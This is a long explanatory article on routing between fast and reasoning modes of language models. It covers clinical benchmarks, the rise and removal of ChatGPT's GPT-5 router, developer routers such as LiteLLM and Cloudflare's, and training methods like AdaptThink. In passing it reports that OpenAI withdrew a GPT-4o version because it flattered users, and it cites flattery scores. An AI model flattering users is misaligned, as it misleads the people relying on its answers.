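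One question was about how a drug disturbs a patient's salt balance. In two of its three attempts, Thinking identified the right mechanism, rejected it as "too trivial" and chose another, while Instant was right in two of three. Models failed the same way on the counting puzzles, where they tried to use irrelevant details. An exam question at least limits the search to a fixed list of options.

Teaching cases may also overstate the benefit of reasoning. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared o3 with GPT-4o on radiology. When given key images, o3 scored 1.14 to GPT-4o's 0.81 on teaching cases, but only 0.79 to 0.77 on real ones. A Gemini model with reasoning scored higher than its older counterpart on the teaching cases and slightly lower on the real ones. These are different models, so the gaps don't isolate the effect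 of reasoning, but the shrinking lead on real cases is a reason to distrust gains measured on tidy ones.

### Several settings in one hospital

A hospital might use one model to list current drugs, assign billing codes, draft the discharge letter and suggest diagnoses the doctor hasn't considered, all from the same record. A single reasoning setting would suit some of these jobs and harm others, so it makes sense to choose for each job whether the model reasons at length or answers directly. The jobs also depend on each other. If the drug list is wrong, the diagnosis step starts from a false fact, and longer reasoning may only produce a more persuasive argument based on it. It therefore makes sense to give the diagnosis step the original note as well as the extracted list.

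Turning reasoning off for extraction and on for diagnosis is a reasonable starting guess, but there is little evidence for it. Many of the 87 BRIDGE tasks involve extraction, and built-in reasoning still raised Qwen3's average when the prompt had no examples. The type of document is also a poor guide. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (2026) found that reasoning models detected 43% of basic errors in reports, compared with 32% for other models. The comparison was again between different models, but the result is plausible because finding a mistake means comparing one part of a report with another. A better guide is whether the record states the answer or the model has to work it out.

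None of these results establishes the right setting for the newest models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the strongest models in the study by Wu and colleagues, and GPT-5.4, which lost accuracy on notes, has since had several successors. A newer model may stay closer to the record while it reasons, or may skip reasoning on an easy extraction. If a model's reasoning can't be turned off, a hospital still has to choose between high and low effort for each clinical job. It can find out whether high effort is better only by running both settings on the same sample of its own records and counting, for each setting, the cases that only that setting gets right.

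## The GPT-5 router in ChatGPT

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced most of ChatGPT's long menu of models with GPT-5, a system that chose for the user. ChatGPT's users ask about many subjects, and few of them know which model suits their question, but until then they had to pick one themselves. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the old menu a "very confusing mess".

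OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses in real time between gpt-5-main, a fast model for most questions, and gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model for harder ones. ChatGPT switched to smaller "mini" versions once a user reached a usage limit. Paying users could bypass the router by selecting GPT-5 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

OpenAI presented the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3. The router's choice could therefore change much more than the amount of reasoning:

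| Test | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions answered correctly | 46% | 55% |
| Short factual questions answered wrongly | 47% | 40% |
| Safe replies when a prompt used a known trick to get help with nonviolent crime | 93.4% | 99.5% |
| Flattery score (lower is better) | 0.052 | 0.040 |

The models answered the factual questions without web search, which ChatGPT normally has, so the gap between them may have been smaller in the product. The safety gap is wider than it looks, because the fast model gave unsafe replies about 13 times as often as the reasoning model. Usage limits also mattered, because a mini model took over once a user reached them. On the same factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left about half unanswered.

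### What the router looked at

The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools the conversation needed and what the user explicitly asked for. OpenAI hasn't published how the router weighed these factors.

Complexity is an imperfect guide for the router, which needs to predict whether the fast model will be wrong and the reasoning model right. The counting puzzles of Gema and colleagues, for example, look hard but are trivial. Reasoning also can't recover an obscure date the model never learned, even though the question looks easy.

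The type of conversation and the need for tools are easier to infer from the text. A request to find a bug in a long program probably needs several dependent steps, while a request for a birthday greeting doesn't. But these signals don't show how much harm a mistake would do. A parent may ask for a child's dose of a common medicine in one short, simple sentence, even though a wrong answer could harm the child.

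The user's stated intent could fill part of that gap. In OpenAI's example, the phrase "think hard about this" could move a request to the reasoning model. Users could then get more reasoning without knowing anything about models, but only if they realized that the question called for it.

### What the training signals rewarded

OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use. The system card lists three signals: when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. OpenAI may have used other signals too, and the relative weights of the signals aren't public.

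When someone reads a quick answer, finds it poor and selects Thinking, the switch suggests that the router should have chosen reasoning. A switch in the other direction suggests that the wait wasn't worth it. But people switch only when they notice a problem. At launch only paying users had the model picker, so the signal probably reflected their habits more than those of free users. A switch could also have nothing to do with reasoning, as when someone left GPT-5 for GPT-4o because the older model sounded friendlier.

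Preference rates depend on what users can see in a reply, including its tone, its length and whether it agrees with them. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users, a fault many people don't mind when they are the ones being flattered. Users may also prefer an answer produced without reasoning simply because it arrives sooner.

Suppose 100 people ask whether two medicines are safe together. The fast model gets 10 answers wrong. The reasoning model takes 30 seconds longer, corrects six of them and introduces no new errors. If users would notice only two of those six errors, the other 98 users see equally good answers and may choose the faster one, so the fast model could win by 98 to 2. Yet if each error costs $50, reasoning saves an average of $3.00 per question, far more than the 32 cents it added in the earlier example. If the comparison hides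 the delay, those 98 choices depend on style instead, and they still don't reflect the four corrected errors that nobody noticed.

People miss some factual errors even when they are asked to look for them. To measure the accuracy of ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI used a language model with web access to check claims, and had humans check the same ones. The two agreed 75% of the time, and when OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the humans. An ordinary user, who isn't checking every claim, will catch fewer than the human checkers.

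Of the three signals, only measured correctness directly rewards correct answers. But since no program can check most advice, a router trained on all three could learn accurate rules for mathematics and still rely mostly on users' preferences when the request is for advice. Running both models on a sample of routed requests and counting how often the router picked the model that answered correctly would settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published such a test.

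### A faulty launch and a crowded backlash

The router had a bug at launch. Goldman reports that within five days OpenAI said it had fixed the bug, raised usage limits and promised further updates. A router that wrongly sends hard questions to the fast model makes the whole product seem less capable, and users can't easily tell whether the router or the model is at fault. Many had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, so they judged all of it by whichever model had answered them.

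The fault can't explain all the anger, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. It retired GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison looked through users' reactions on Reddit and identified the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest single complaint (*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025). Some people had treated the older models as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Others thought GPT-5 was too small an improvement, whichever model answered.

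Many critics nevertheless blamed the router, and some suspected that OpenAI was using it to pass off cheaper models as the new one. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that the system might send parts of one query to different models and combine answers that didn't agree, but said this was unconfirmed. The system card describes a router that chooses one model. The router also couldn't explain poor results for developers who used the reasoning models directly through OpenAI's programming interface.

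On August 12, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and told them that most would want Auto. It also restored GPT-4o for paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat. Three days later, the company made GPT-5's default personality warmer. Most of these changes dealt with tone and control, and they don't show how often the router chose badly after it was fixed.

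### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI also began using the router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those in which a user showed signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. OpenAI's reason, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, was that these models responded better to people in distress. A possible explanation, from the system card, is that reasoning lets a model work through OpenAI's guidelines before it replies.

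This use of the router is better justified than routing by complexity. A message from someone in a crisis may be short and easy to understand, but a bad reply could do great harm. Routing now depended partly on how much harm an error could do, at least for one kind of error that the router could recognize from the text.

It also took back some of the control that users had just regained, because the routing applied even to people who had selected a model that doesn't reason. Someone who had fought to get GPT-4o back, perhaps because they confided in it, could find another model answering when the conversation was most personal. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would identify the active model when asked, but users would only ask if they suspected a change. This is a serious objection for adults who chose their model deliberately, but a person in acute distress may struggle to judge which model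 would serve them best.

OpenAI soon changed this arrangement. On October 3, it announced an update to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, and said the update made Instant as good as GPT-5 Thinking in these conversations. The router would now send them to Instant so that users got help sooner. GPT-4o users could still be switched to another model, but no longer to one that reasoned at length. The announcement included no test results to support the claim of equal quality.

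### The removal for Free and Go users

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped switching automatically to reasoning for users of the Free plan and of Go, a cheap subscription. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI described the change in the release notes for GPT-5.2, where the magazine WIRED noticed it.

The router had greatly increased the use of reasoning. Shortly after the launch, Altman said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan. The Decoder reports these figures in *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which summarizes WIRED's report. Some of the rise on Plus may have come from people selecting the new Thinking option themselves. But among free users, an increase of at least sevenfold suggests that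 most people who got reasoning from the router would never have selected it. The figures don't show whether the router chose the right questions for reasoning, or how many answers improved.

An unnamed source said that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. No figure for the drop has been published. The claim is plausible, since OpenAI had already acted on complaints about speed. On September 17 it had introduced a control for thinking time and shortened the default for Plus users. It had also added a button that cut the reasoning short and produced an answer at once.

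OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. It wrote in the release notes that the change would "maximize choice", and it told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. The first reason is weak, because these users could still select Thinking but could no longer let ChatGPT decide. The second is more convincing as a description of what people liked, but it has the same limitation as the preference signal in training. Users can tell that a reply took two minutes much more easily than they can tell that a fast reply was wrong.

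Critics saw cost as a motive for the router. Gizmodo argued that OpenAI expected many free users not to notice that they were getting its cheapest model. The Decoder also mentioned cost, and added that instant answers suit a company that counts daily visits but not a user who wants a good answer. It argued that OpenAI should have taught people why some answers are worth waiting for.

The evidence doesn't show which motive drove the decision, because reasoning was both slower and more expensive. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router at that point, which fits the cost explanation because they pay more, and OpenAI's account because they may be more willing to wait for better models. Free users paid nothing for the tokens but suffered the consequences of wrong answers. OpenAI paid for the tokens and lost visits when answers were slow, but a wrong answer that nobody noticed did it little harm.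 A company that sets its default to suit its own interests will therefore offer less reasoning than its users would choose if they could see the errors.

Both outlets also worried about safety, because the router had previously sent people in distress to reasoning models. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests. But the release notes show that OpenAI had already switched those conversations from reasoning models to Instant in October, so the December change probably made little difference to them.

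### From a router to a slider

OpenAI kept adjusting how long models thought at the settings users had chosen. On January 10, 2026, it shortened the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because, it said, users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally shortened Extended and didn't restore it until February 4. Choosing a setting therefore lets users control thinking time only relative to the other settings, because OpenAI decides how long the model thinks at each one.

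Meanwhile, OpenAI made automatic switching less prominent, moving it from the main menu into a settings panel in March. The picker introduced on June 10 offered Plus and Pro users Instant, Medium (formerly Standard) and High (formerly Extended). Only Pro users could also select Extra High and two Pro levels. Users could choose whether to let Instant switch to Medium when a request seemed to need it.

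Users couldn't always see when ChatGPT had switched to reasoning by itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from that period, ChatGPT always displayed a sign of thinking when a user had selected Thinking, but might not when Instant had switched automatically and reasoned only briefly. This made it harder for users to learn which questions benefited from reasoning, and so to choose well when the choice was left to them.

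On August 6, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider to set how much the model thinks. Free and Go users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a Think button for harder questions. OpenAI said that moving the slider up should feel like the same model taking more time, rather than a switch to a model with a different tone. This addressed a defect of the original system, where asking for more reasoning also changed the personality users got.

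The Decoder doubted that the slider would help, since most users had ignored the old model switcher and might ignore this too. Figures from 2025 support that doubt. Before the router, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model, though the figure may refer to requests rather than users. A more visible button may raise that share but still leave it well below the share that would benefit.

A better fast model makes this less of a problem because it leaves fewer errors for reasoning to correct. In OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna's replies were about 62% less likely than GPT-5.5 Instant's to contain a factual error. The comparison doesn't measure how many of Luna's remaining errors the Think button would remove.

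In December 2025, OpenAI said it might bring automatic switching back for free users once the technology improved. Instead, on September 14, 2026, it removed automatic switching for Plus and Pro users too, except for safety. A month later, it warned these users on its help page that asking ChatGPT to "think harder," the phrase OpenAI had used to explain the router in 2025, would no longer change the thinking level.

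OpenAI added GPT-6 to ChatGPT on October 7 and GPT-6.2 in late November, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026). By then the rules for ordinary chat differed by plan. The table combines information from the consumer help page with OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

| Plan | What the user can choose | Automatic reasoning for complex requests |
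|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Instant or Think | No |
| Plus | Instant, Medium or High | No |
| Pro | The same, plus Extra High and Pro | No |
| Business | The same levels as Pro | Yes, unless the user turns it off |
| Enterprise and Edu | The same levels as Pro, if the workspace allows them | Only in workspaces set up for specialized medical routing |

Business users who select Instant can still use up their reasoning allowance, because ChatGPT may add reasoning automatically. The medical exception is easier to justify than a general router, because an organization that sets it up knows what kind of questions its staff ask and roughly how serious an error would be. OpenAI could not know either of these things about an anonymous user in 2025.

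GPT-6 can also shorten the wait by starting to answer while it continues to think or use tools, then adding what it finds. Users see something sooner, which removes much of the case against reasoning at length. But the model may have to correct its opening words later, and a user who reads only the beginning could leave with an answer written before the reasoning was finished.

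## Routers that developers place in front of a model

OpenAI had to build one router for all ChatGPT users. Developers can put their own router in front of a model, and their job is easier because they know what their product is for. By late 2026 several companies offered such routers, usually promising lower costs. A router can also make answers more accurate, but only if something in the request predicts whether reasoning will help.

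### Equals signs as a predictor

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked for such a predictor in tests of prompted step-by-step answers. They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared step-by-step answers with direct ones. Working in steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks a program could carry out (such as sorting words), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with the steps and 56.1 without them.

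They also ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions, including MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. They split the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. As much as 95% of the total gain from working in steps came from the group with an equals sign. Outside mathematics, they found no feature that indicated when the steps would help.

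A router can't apply this rule directly, because it has to choose before the model writes anything. In one word problem from the study, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The problem contains no equals sign, but a model solving it would probably write 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40. The router would have to predict whether the model's working will contain a calculation, which is probably easy for an arithmetic problem and harder for a question about contract law.

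Even for such problems, reasoning may not be the best choice. Sprague and colleagues mostly got better results when models wrote a short program for a computer to run than when the models did the calculation in text. A router that only turns reasoning on or off can't select that method. The equals sign is also a worse guide to when newer models should reason, since built-in reasoning raised Qwen3's scores on clinical text that has little to do with algebra.

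### Reasoning switched by subject

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Reason*, built a router for vLLM, open-source software that many organizations use to run models on their own servers. It handles a request in four steps:

1. A program that passes web traffic along intercepts the request and hands it to the router.
2. A small language model called ModernBERT converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
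3. A classifier uses the embedding to decide whether the request is a simple factual question or needs reasoning. Other classifiers check for personal data and for attempts to get around safety rules.
4. The router sends the request on with reasoning on or off, and the answer goes back to the user.

The classifier learned from about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, all from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers then tested the router on MMLU-Pro, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the model behind it:

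| | With the router | Without the router |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.57% | 48.33% |
| Average delay | 13.09 seconds | 24.76 seconds |
| Average tokens | 887.5 | 1,722.1 |

The router cut delay by 47.1% and token use by 48.5%. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 14 subjects, by more than 20 points in business and economics. Results were mixed in mathematics and biology, and the router did poorly in engineering and computer science. Token use fell most in subjects such as history, law and health, where the router rarely turned reasoning on. Even in mathematics and physics, delay fell by over 40%.

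The savings are believable, since any router that turns reasoning off for many requests will save tokens. The gain in accuracy is much harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues ran the model without the router in six ways, combining two prompts with different reasoning settings, but don't say which produced the 48.33%. If reasoning was always on, a ten-point gain means that at least 10% of the questions were right only when the model answered directly. This could happen if a token limit cut off many answers, as in the diagnosis test by Adewuyi and colleagues. If the 48.33% is an average over good and bad settings, a developer could have gained some of the ten points just by picking a good setting.

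The classifier's test was also unusually easy, because its training data probably included the test questions. Real requests are messier than exam questions and often don't belong to any subject.

A more basic limit of sorting by subject is that a router that uses one mode for all economics questions can't correct any of the flips within economics, where one question asks for a definition and the next for a calculation. It can improve on a single fixed setting only if reasoning helps in some subjects and hurts in others. The vLLM project has since stopped relying on subject alone. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes a version that combines thirteen types of signal, including keywords, the request's language and its similarity in meaning to other texts. This version also tracks how often each model makes things up and uses those rates in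 later choices.

### When a router pays

Suppose that out of 100 requests, a model gets 80 right in both modes, 8 only with reasoning, 5 only when it answers directly, and 7 in neither. Always reasoning gets 88 right and always answering directly gets 85. A perfect router would get 93, although random variation between runs inflates that figure. A real router affects accuracy only on the 13 requests where the modes differ:

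*accuracy = 80% + 13% × share of the differing requests on which the router picks the right mode*

To beat always reasoning, the router has to choose correctly on more than 8 (about 62%) of the 13 requests where the choice matters. A coin flip would give 86.5%, which is worse than always reasoning. A classifier could agree with human labels of "simple" and "complex" on 90 of 100 requests and still fall short, because all ten disagreements could be among those 13.

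The threshold depends on how evenly the flips divide between the two modes. In Senthil Kumar's test of Qwen3-14B, 29 prompts passed only with reasoning off and 26 only with it on, so a router would need to be right on 53% of them. On the British exam for physicians, only Thinking was right on six questions and only Instant on one, so the threshold was 86%. Where reasoning rarely does harm, a router can save money but can barely improve accuracy.

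A router may be worth using just because it saves money. The next table uses the earlier assumption that reasoning adds 32 cents to the cost of a request, counting both tokens and waiting time. Both imperfect routers turn reasoning on for 30% of requests. The table lists the average cost of a request, including the cost of errors but not the basic price of a direct answer.

| Choice | Right per 100 | Error costs $2 | Error costs $10 | Error costs $50 |
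|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 85 | $0.30 | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Always reasoning | 88 | $0.56 | $1.52 | $6.32 |
| Router right on 7 of 13 | 87 | $0.36 | $1.40 | $6.60 |
| Router right on 9 of 13 | 89 | $0.32 | $1.20 | $5.60 |
| Perfect router | 93 | $0.17 | $0.73 | $3.53 |

When errors cost very little, neither imperfect router beats always answering directly. When an error costs $10, the weaker router is cheaper than always reasoning or always answering directly, even though it misses the 62% threshold. When an error costs $50, it does worse than always reasoning. A developer therefore needs a rough estimate of what an error costs to judge whether a router is accurate enough.

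A test should also compare the router with random routing, because sending requests to a cheap model at random saves money too. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many companies' models through one interface, made this comparison in its *Auto Routing Benchmark*. It tested two of its own routers on three Gemini models at different prices, against a control that spent the same amount but shuffled which request went to which model. Both routers saved about 58%. On 90 questions with exact answers, the router that sorted requests by meaning got 82 right and did significantly better than the control. The router that scored complexity with fixed rules got 71 right and did not do significantly better. A vendor's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but this one deserves less because LiteLLM reported a poor result for one of its routers.

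Savings per request can be small. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* reports that one deployment saved $12,249 (51.1%) on 272,876 requests over four months, or about 4.5 cents per request. If the router caused one additional error in every hundred requests, it would save money only if each error cost less than about $4.50.

### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) introduces a router that chooses between models rather than between modes of one model. Cloudflare runs a large network that carries website traffic, and its AI Gateway passes requests from a developer's application to AI models. A classifier on that network evaluates each request, and the router then weighs the expected quality of the answer against the price of the tokens.

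InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) reports that the classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and context dependence. Complexity alone wouldn't be enough, because a simply worded request like "do the same for the other file" makes no sense without the earlier conversation, which may have been about a difficult piece of code.

In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Whether that is a good trade depends on the price of a failure. The router saves two thirds of what Opus costs per task, but fails on ten more tasks per hundred:

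*break-even price of a failure = (2/3 × cost of a task with Opus) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 6.7 × cost of a task with Opus*

If Opus costs 30 cents per task, the router is the better choice only when a failure costs less than $2. A failure may cost less than that in a draft that someone will rewrite anyway, but it almost certainly costs more in a change to a company's billing code, unless a program can catch it. With reliable tests, a developer could send every task through the router and repeat the failed ones with Opus. If the router failed on 30 tasks in 100, the average cost per task would be 10 cents for the router plus 30% of 30 cents for Opus, or 19 cents, compared with 30 cents for using Opus on every task.

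A success rate counts every failure equally, so it can't show whether the stakes score works. If the score works, the router's additional failures should mostly be on tasks where they do little damage, and the ten-point gap would overstate the harm. Otherwise, some of them will be on the tasks where failure does the most damage. Testing this would require a benchmark that weights each failure by the damage it does and compares the total with the stakes score on and off.

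### Difficulty and stakes

Difficulty affects how likely a model is to be wrong in each mode, and stakes are what an error would cost. The value of reasoning is the reduction in the error rate multiplied by the price of an error, so a router needs an estimate of both. Here are four invented requests, with reasoning again adding 32 cents:

| Request | Error rate, off → on | Price of an error | Value of reasoning |
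|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a name for a playlist | 1% → 1% | $0.10 | $0.00 |
| Solve a chess puzzle for fun | 60% → 20% | $0.10 | $0.04 |
| Copy an account number into a payment | 0.1% → 0.1% | $5,000 | $0.00 |
| Check whether a company's tax filing breaks a rule | 30% → 15% | $1,000 | $150.00 |

A router based only on difficulty would spend 32 cents on the chess puzzle and get 4 cents of value. If it were based only on stakes, it would turn on reasoning for the account number, where reasoning doesn't reduce errors. That request still carries an expected loss of $5, but a program that compares the two numbers would protect against that loss better than a longer chain of thought.

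The router described in Merge's *Intelligent routing* scores how hard a request is, then estimates the chance that each available model, at each reasoning level, will handle a request that hard. It drops the options that fall below a quality bar and chooses among the rest according to whether the developer wants to save money or time. The bar should vary with the stakes of the request, because a 95% chance of success is plenty for the chess puzzle but far too low for the payment.

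Ambiguous requests need different handling from difficult ones. When a request leaves out something essential, like the dog's weight in the *AbstentionBench* example, a router that treats the request as difficult may send it to a stronger model, and the developer then pays more for a more elaborate guess.

### What a prompt leaves out

Someone who asks a model to convert a list of amounts from euros to dollars might be writing a travel blog or completing a tax return. An error matters far more on the tax return, but a classifier that sees only the prompt will score both requests the same. Users also rarely mention in the prompt whether anyone will check the answer.

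Developers often already know the stakes of a request, because they know which page of the application it came from and whether the answer goes to an employee for review or straight into a payment system. Labeling the request, or fixing the reasoning setting for each feature, is more reliable than using a classifier to infer the stakes from the wording.

Whether a model will get a prompt wrong also depends on the model, not just the prompt, so it can change when the developer replaces the model. A router trained on the flips of last year's model may keep requesting reasoning on questions that the current one answers easily. Developers can check a router with LiteLLM's shadow evaluation, which tries a new configuration on a sample of live requests while users still get their usual answers. In one such test, the routed answers matched or beat the existing model's on 88.1% of 143 turns. The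 other 17 or so were worse, and a developer would want to read those before switching.

Some of the missing information is in earlier messages. LiteLLM reports that when it began giving its classifier the previous turns of a conversation (three by default), the classifier's accuracy on follow-up requests rose from 14% to 78%. The change cost at most 61 cents per 1,000 requests.

### Stakes in a long agent session

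Three turns are much too few for an agent, a model that carries out a task by calling tools repeatedly, because each call can reach the router as a separate request. According to InfoQ, practitioners doubted whether Cloudflare's stakes score would stay reliable over a long agent session. Their doubt is reasonable even without a published measurement. Suppose a developer begins by warning that the agent is connected to the live payroll database. Sixty calls later, the newest text is a list of file names and an instruction to run the next script, which will delete a column of salaries. A classifier that reads only the recent turns would score this request as routine and could send it to a cheap model.

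Keeping the highest stakes score from anywhere in the session would remedy this but lose most of the savings, because a single mention of payroll would send every later call to the expensive model, including hundreds that only list files or read documentation. Having the classifier read the whole session instead would make each classification slower and more expensive, and the classifier could still miss the warning because it is one sentence among thousands.

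Changing models in the middle of a session loses the benefit of the prompt cache, where providers store the processed form of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to process the whole history again at every call. TrueFoundry's *Auto Routing* explains that this cache belongs to one model, so a new model has to read the full history uncached. Morph, another company that offers a router, recommends that developers stop classifying once a session passes roughly 60,000 tokens and stay with the current model. This works well if the stakes were clear at the start, but a session that began with harmless questions and reached the payroll database later would still be using the cheap model for its most dangerous step.

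The vendors disagree about how strictly a router should keep a session on one model. LiteLLM turned off its version of this feature by default after finding that it lowered quality without reducing cost. Morph's lock, however, applies only to very long sessions, where rereading the history is most expensive.

Signals from the session can help a router judge difficulty. LiteLLM's router moves a request up one tier when the agent is stuck in a loop of retries, which no classifier could have detected from the first prompt. High stakes produce no similar signal, because a destructive command can succeed on the first attempt. The agent's next action indicates the stakes better than the conversation does. A developer can list the tools that delete data, send money or contact customers, and require a stronger model or a person's approval before any of them runs, regardless of the router's score.

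## Training a model to choose for itself

A router has to predict how another model will do on a request, whereas a model that learns to choose for itself can be trained using its own results with and without reasoning. Several groups have published methods for teaching open models this kind of adaptive reasoning. The model usually makes the choice with the first token of its reply, which either starts the reasoning or skips it.

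### Examples in both modes

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, trained models in two stages. In the first, the models learned to write both kinds of reply by imitating about 1.2 million solutions to mathematics problems. Half were long solutions with reasoning, written by DeepSeek-R1, and half were direct solutions written by DeepSeek-V3. A program had already removed any solutions with wrong answers. Each solution began with a control token that indicated its mode.

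After this stage a model can use either mode, but it chooses badly. The 7-billion-parameter version skipped reasoning almost as often on the much harder 2024 AIME problems (42.5%) as on MATH-500, a set of high-school competition problems (45.2%). It scored 50.9% on the AIME, while a version that always reasoned scored 65.6%.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If the scoring rewards brevity as well as correctness, the model learns to skip reasoning when it can answer correctly without it. How much accuracy it gives up to save tokens depends on the scoring formula.

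### AdaptThink's bonus for answering directly

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, set the goal of answering directly as often as possible without becoming less accurate than the original model. They turned this into a score for each attempt:

*score = δ if the model answered directly + correctness − the original model's accuracy on that question*

Correctness is 1 or 0, and the researchers estimated the original model's accuracy from 16 attempts made before training. Since the last term is the same for both modes, training favors skipping the reasoning when

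*accuracy without reasoning + δ > accuracy with reasoning*

The left side must also exceed the original model's accuracy. The main experiments used δ = 0.05. Suppose both the model and the original get a type of question right 92% of the time with reasoning. If the model gets 90% right without reasoning, the left side is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, which exceeds 0.92, so the model should skip reasoning. If it gets only 80% right, the left side is 0.85 and the model should reason.

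Under the earlier cost rule, δ is the added cost of reasoning divided by the cost of an error. If reasoning adds 32 cents, δ should be 0.05 when an error costs $6.40 and about 0.006 when an error costs $50. But training builds a single value of δ into the weights, so the model will skip reasoning as readily on a tax filing as on homework.

The threshold is also less exact than the formula suggests. The model saw each question only once and made eight attempts at it in each mode, which is far too few to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 92% one. It can learn the difference only from many similar questions, so the rule should work best for types of question the model can recognize.

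Zhang and colleagues trained two small models that DeepSeek had taught to imitate R1's reasoning. These results are for the smaller one, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The changes are averages over the three tests. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems.

| δ | GSM8K answered directly | MATH-500 answered directly | AIME 2024 answered directly | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
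| 0 | 70.4% | 50.0% | 0.2% | +5.5 points | −32.8% |
| 0.02 | 75.7% | 62.6% | 21.3% | +2.9 points | −38.6% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% | +2.4 points | −53.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 90.4% | 83.5% | −0.5 points | −64.5% |

Even with no bonus, the model learned to skip reasoning on most of the easy problems. One GSM8K question asks how far apart two cars traveling at 60 and 70 miles per hour will be two hours after one passes the other. The original 7-billion-parameter model generated more than 2,600 tokens before answering 20 miles.

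Better choices about when to reason account for only part of the gains in accuracy, because the training also gave the model more practice at mathematics. Another reinforcement learning method, which kept reasoning on for every question, gained 2.0 points.

When the model can't solve a question in either mode, both accuracies are close to zero, so the rule's bonus favors skipping reasoning. This saves tokens, but the user still gets a wrong answer. The effect may explain why the smaller model, which solves less than a third of AIME problems, answered 40.4% of them directly, while the larger one, which solves more than half, did so on only 6.3%. The starting model also matters, since another model of the smaller size that Xu and colleagues trained with AdaptThink skipped reasoning on just 4.2%.

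### Collapse into one mode

The most common failure in this kind of training is mode collapse, where the model uses the same mode for every question. Zhang and colleagues started from models that always reasoned, so ordinary reinforcement learning had no direct answers to reward and the models kept reasoning. AdaptThink avoids this by fixing the first token during training. Half of the attempts at each question skip reasoning, and the other half start with a word such as "Alright" that leads into reasoning.

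A model that already has both modes can instead learn to always answer directly. In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images of documents. When they used GRPO, the group-based method DeepSeek used for R1, the model soon stopped reasoning altogether, even on hard questions.

Xu and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all four attempts at a question are right, and the two that answer directly get a bonus of 0.05. The rewards are 1.05, 1.05, 1 and 1, so the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then discourages the two correct pieces of reasoning as strongly as if their answers had been wrong. Xu and colleagues instead calculate the scores from correctness alone, then add a small bonus to direct answers that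 are right. In this example, the answers with reasoning would score 0 rather than −1.

The second cause is that GRPO divides the influence of each attempt by its number of tokens, so a token in a direct reply of 500 tokens counts 40 times as much as one in a reply of 20,000. Xu and colleagues chose a weighting that reduces this ratio to about 4. They also gave the control token ten times its normal weight, because otherwise its signal was lost among those of thousands of other tokens and the mix of modes hardly changed.

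Their 7-billion-parameter model then chose much better:

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 90.6% | 65.6% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy, never reasoning | 75.1% | 25.5% | 20.2% |
| Accuracy, model chooses | 92.4% | 69.2% | 64.6% |
| Share answered directly when the model chooses | 77.6% | 12.5% | 9.6% |

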